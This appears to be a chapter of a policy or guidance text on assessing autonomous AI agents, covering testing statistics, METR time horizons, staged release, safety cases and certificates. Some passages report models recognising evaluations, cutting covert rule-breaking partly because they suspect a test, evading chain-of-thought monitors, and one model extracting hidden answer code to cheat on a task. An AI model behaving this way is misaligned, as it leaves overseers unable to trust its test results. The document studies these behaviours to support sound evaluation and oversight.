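Suppose a welfare agency has an agent that checks 10,000 claims a month and stops 1,000 payments of $900 each. It is wrong about 200 of them, the same number of mistakes as the refund agent makes. The agency records those mistakes as a saving of $180,000. Even after subtracting the families' losses, there is a net gain of $540,000 a month, because the 800 correct decisions save $720,000. If the agency repays the families three months later, their financial loss falls almost to zero.

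By then some families may have lost their homes. An assessor could try to include this harm by putting a price on it. If 10 of the 200 families are evicted, the agent is worth running only when the price per eviction is below $54,000. Nobody can defend a figure that precise, but leaving evictions out of the calculation has the same effect as pricing them at zero.

Agreeing on a price still wouldn't settle the matter, because the total doesn't show who is harmed. The shop loses $60 at a time and profits from using the agent. The 200 families bear all the harm from a system that saves other people money, and they had no say in whether to use it. The mistakes also wouldn't fall on people at random. If the agent treats an unanswered letter as a sign that a claim is false, it will be wrong most often about people who are ill, have moved or read poorly.

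American courts have faced the same choice without AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, even though the state would keep paying some people who weren't entitled to the money. In the example, this rule could cost the agency up to $720,000 for each month the hearings take, to protect families from losing $180,000. The Court decided that people who depend on the money to live mustn't go without it while they wait. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. The judges weighed what the person stood to lose, the chance of a mistake, how far another safeguard would reduce that chance, and the cost to the government. An assessor could weigh the same four things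 without converting an eviction into dollars.

They point towards a low level of autonomy for the welfare agent. It could collect records and flag claims that look wrong, while a caseworker decides each case, as at ExxonMobil's A2. In Canada, the system would still need an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists eligibility for benefits among the decisions its rules cover, and the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

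The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights. For this agent, fail-safe would mean that a family's payments continue if nobody reviews its case. Under MiDAS, by contrast, a missing reply was enough for a finding of fraud.

If a caseworker spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 flagged claims, the checks will take 500 hours and cost $15,000 at the wage of the shop's reviewers. The shop had good reason not to spend that much on checking every refund. At the same 70% catch rate, though, the agency's checks would spare 140 families a month from having to appeal, at about $107 each. The other 60 would still need to appeal, and would need their payments to continue until the appeal is heard. If the agency can't afford the three caseworkers this takes, it should have the agent flag only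 as many claims as its staff can examine.

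## What testing can show before deployment

The calculations for the refund agent used an error rate of 2 in 100 as if it were known. Before launch, the shop can only estimate that rate by testing, and a small test leaves a wide range of plausible rates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop gives the agent 300 old requests that staff have already decided correctly, and the agent gets 6 wrong. The best estimate of its error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At 10,000 requests a month, that range is about 70 to 430 wrong refund decisions.

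A test with no mistakes also leaves a lot of room for doubt. If an agent fails a share p of the time, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Failure rate they still allow | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
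| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that a disaster is rare can take a very long time. To show that the chance of a runaway is below 1% a month, the shop would need 300 months, or 25 years, without one. It should therefore install the daily cap instead of trying to prove that it doesn't need one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the shop runs 30 requests ten times each, it learns little more than it would from running each once. The same problem arises when developers fix a mistake and rerun the test that exposed it. The agent now passes those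 300 requests, but the shop needs new ones to find out whether it has improved on others.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and can't correct its mistakes finishes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it needs to get about 99.9% of steps right. Counting steps instead of jobs doesn't make that reliability easier to prove. Thirty clean jobs contain 3,000 clean steps, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1% a step. At that rate, about 10% of 100-step jobs would fail, the same figure as in the table for 30 clean runs.

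### METR's time horizons

The best-known general measure of what agents can do on their own is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results. In the form that METR (2026) described in March, the chance of success is

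1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds four times in five, and the formula puts it at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. METR's figures for GPT-5 were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about half a minute. That estimate is unreliable because the curve fits very short tasks badly, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon to check it against. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still,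 a company that wants 99% reliability can learn very little from a 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, based on how long they take people. It isn't the length of time an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score.

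Newer data from inside OpenAI fits this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded alone on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap probably arises because the two organisations count hours differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need, and an experienced employee would often need fewer.

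METR itself warned in May 2026 that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and its own analyses give several reasons:

- The set had only about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours, so the strongest models had few tasks left to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the small share that METR had made public.
- The curve can react oddly. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was better than the real one.
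- The human times are rough. Where METR's staff had to estimate how long a task takes, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.
- Changing the tasks changes the trend. With a larger set, the time in which horizons had doubled since 2024 went from 109 days to 89, as METR (2026) reported in January.

Test results can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A deployer should therefore read the records of an agent's successes as well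 as its failures, since the agent may have reached the right result in a way the deployer would not allow.

The 16-hour limit applied to the tasks METR was using in May. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a newer set. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A time horizon can help a company decide which jobs are worth trying with an agent, but not whether the agent is reliable enough for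 a particular job.

### When real use differs from the test

Even a large, careful test measures the agent only on the requests it includes. Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong but 10% of requests about gifts, where the customer didn't place the order. In a July test, gifts make up 5% of requests and the overall error rate is about 1.5%. In the week after Christmas they make up 40%, and the rate rises to 4.6% although the agent hasn't changed. The shop could have foreseen this by reporting the error rate for each kind of request separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. They also warn that existing tests capture real conditions only in part and that their results can change with small changes in wording.

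Attackers look for requests that testing missed. If one false story in 1,000 persuades the agent to pay, a test with 300 false stories has about a 74% chance of finding none that work. A fraudster who uses a language model to write 1,000 stories has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Testers should try many versions of a request and record how much effort it takes to fool the agent. The payment system must still enforce its limits when someone succeeds.

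The agent may also change after the test, whether through stored notes or because its developer replaces the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it detects that it is in one. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one of each, would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

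There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

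Test recognition was still a problem in 2026. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. These reports suggest which way models are changing, but they give no rate that a deployer could use.

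An assessor learns much less from a test if unsafe models can recognise it. For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and that a safe model always passes. If the test catches 90% of unsafe models, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to about 98%. If unsafe models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, a pass raises that confidence to only about 82%, which hardly justifies running the test.

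METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Whether a model can recognise a test matters less for the refund agent, because the shop is mostly measuring ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a receipt will misread it whether or not it detects a test. Recognising a test matters more for deliberate conduct, such as using a login it finds or hiding a failure. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, but the most realistic evidence comes from real use, which the shop can begin without letting the agent take any action.

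### Releasing in stages

The staged widening of access that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend can also run in reverse, since they want continuous evaluation to show when to take access away. For the refund agent, there could be five stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | Signs for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Answer old requests, with no link to real accounts | An acceptable error rate on new requests; the payment system blocks every forbidden action | Does not apply |
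| Beside staff, without effect | Read live requests and record decisions that nobody carries out | A month of results close to those of the test, for each kind of request | Much worse results on some requests or customers |
| Approved actions | Propose refunds for staff to approve | Staff catch most planted errors; few proposals need changing | Staff approve planted errors; rejections rise |
| Capped live use | Pay up to $50 a refund and $5,000 a day | Three months of sampled checks within the predicted range; a successful drill of the stop switch | Too many errors, an unexplained stop at the cap, or any attempt to exceed its authority |
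| Wider use | Pay up to $500 a refund and $50,000 a day | Regular renewal of the approval | The same signs, or a new model or tool |

Running the agent beside staff is cheap, and the shop can record 10,000 decisions in a month. If the error rate is 2%, that narrows the estimate to between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But the shop has to compare the agent's decisions with the correct answers, not just with its staff's decisions, because staff make mistakes too. Running MiDAS beside Michigan's examiners would have revealed little, because both used the same rules. This stage also can't show how customers will respond to the agent, because none have dealt with it yet.

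The shop can use its predicted error rate to help decide when to move the agent down a stage. If it predicts 2% and checks 200 random decisions a week, it expects 4 mistakes. It could decide in advance to move the agent down if it finds 10 or more. This would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 100 if the true rate were still 2%, but in about three weeks out of four if the rate had risen to 6%. If the agent even once reveals one customer's address to another, or tries to pay a card that didn't pay for the order, the shop should withdraw the agent's access at once.

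The shop can scale back its use of the agent only if it still has people who can do the work. If it dismissed its refund staff when it expanded the agent's use, it will be under pressure to ignore a bad week. As at the hospital, the decision to scale back should belong to someone whose budget doesn't depend on keeping the agent.

Stages are unlikely to reveal rare disasters either. If the chance of a runaway is 1% a month, there is a 97% chance that three months of capped use will pass without one. The limits protect the shop at every stage, and it shouldn't remove them just because nothing has gone wrong yet. Stages also take time, and the delay can do harm when the current arrangement is poor. The hospital whose nurses are four hours behind with their messages has good reason to move faster, but even there, running the sorting agent beside the nurses for a week would do patients little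 harm.

### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI make them too, because these developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

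Feng and colleagues list four parts of a safety case, which the refund agent can illustrate:

- The objectives state what safe means here, for example that no fault can cost the shop more than $50,000 in a day.
- The arguments explain why the system meets them. The payment system stops the agent at the limit, so the objective doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.
- The evidence supports each argument, such as records of tests in which staff tried to exceed the cap and failed.
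- The scope says where the argument holds. This one covers one shop and one payment system, and a new payment system would need a new case.

Writing the argument down lets people challenge a particular step. A critic of this case might ask who can change the cap, or whether a second agent with its own cap would double the loss. A questionnaire can't easily cover such points because its questions are the same for every system.

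The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", after 30 years of successful flying, had undermined the safety case. The team set out to document that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for ways it wasn't. A reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, and who can refuse approval, reduces this risk.

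A harder problem for advanced AI is that the evidence may not exist. The shop's case rests on a cap that staff can test, but a developer who argues that a model will never try to evade its monitors can't rely on clean test results if the model can recognise the tests. METR considers it impossible to check this with ordinary tests before release, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For such claims, a safety case is most useful when it shows exactly which step lacks good evidence. Its author should then limit what the system can reach instead of writing a more confident argument.

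### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a similar document for a narrower claim. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy, on their five-level scale, at which an agent can operate with a given model, instructions and tools in a given environment. The developer would send an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" arguing, with evidence, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would accompany the agent so that other developers, and even other agents, could read it. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's tools or environment changed, although minor changes could be approved faster.

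Certificates would be most useful when agents from different companies work together. A company can't inspect the design of a supplier's agent, but before its own agent exchanges orders with it, the company could check whether the supplier's agent is supposed to consult a person when committing to a price. Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help developers choose a workable mix of agents. A group of only level-1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a group of level-5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer.

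But a certificate would be no better than the scale itself at measuring harm. Tests also can't prove that an agent will go "no higher" than its level, because they can support a claim that something never happens only up to the 3/n limit. If an agent asked for approval in all 300 private tests, it might still act without asking once in every 100 uses. A payment system that blocks any payment without approval gives better protection, and the certificate adds little where such a control exists.

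Renewing certificates could also be a heavy burden. An agent that 5,000 businesses connect to their own databases works in 5,000 environments, and many developers release new versions every few weeks. The issuing body would have to certify broad types of environment rather than each one, so businesses would learn less about their own cases. If certificates lapsed faster than the body could renew them, people might start relying on expired ones, which could be worse than having none.

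Both safety cases and certificates need reviewers who can refuse approval. Feng and colleagues suggest METR as a possible issuer of certificates, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR published a study in November 2026 of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence as proprietary. Outside testers' access still depends on company policy, whereas bank examiners work under much stricter standards of independence. An issuer of certificates would need a legal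 right to test the agent, publish its findings and withdraw the certificate, and its income shouldn't depend on how many certificates it grants.
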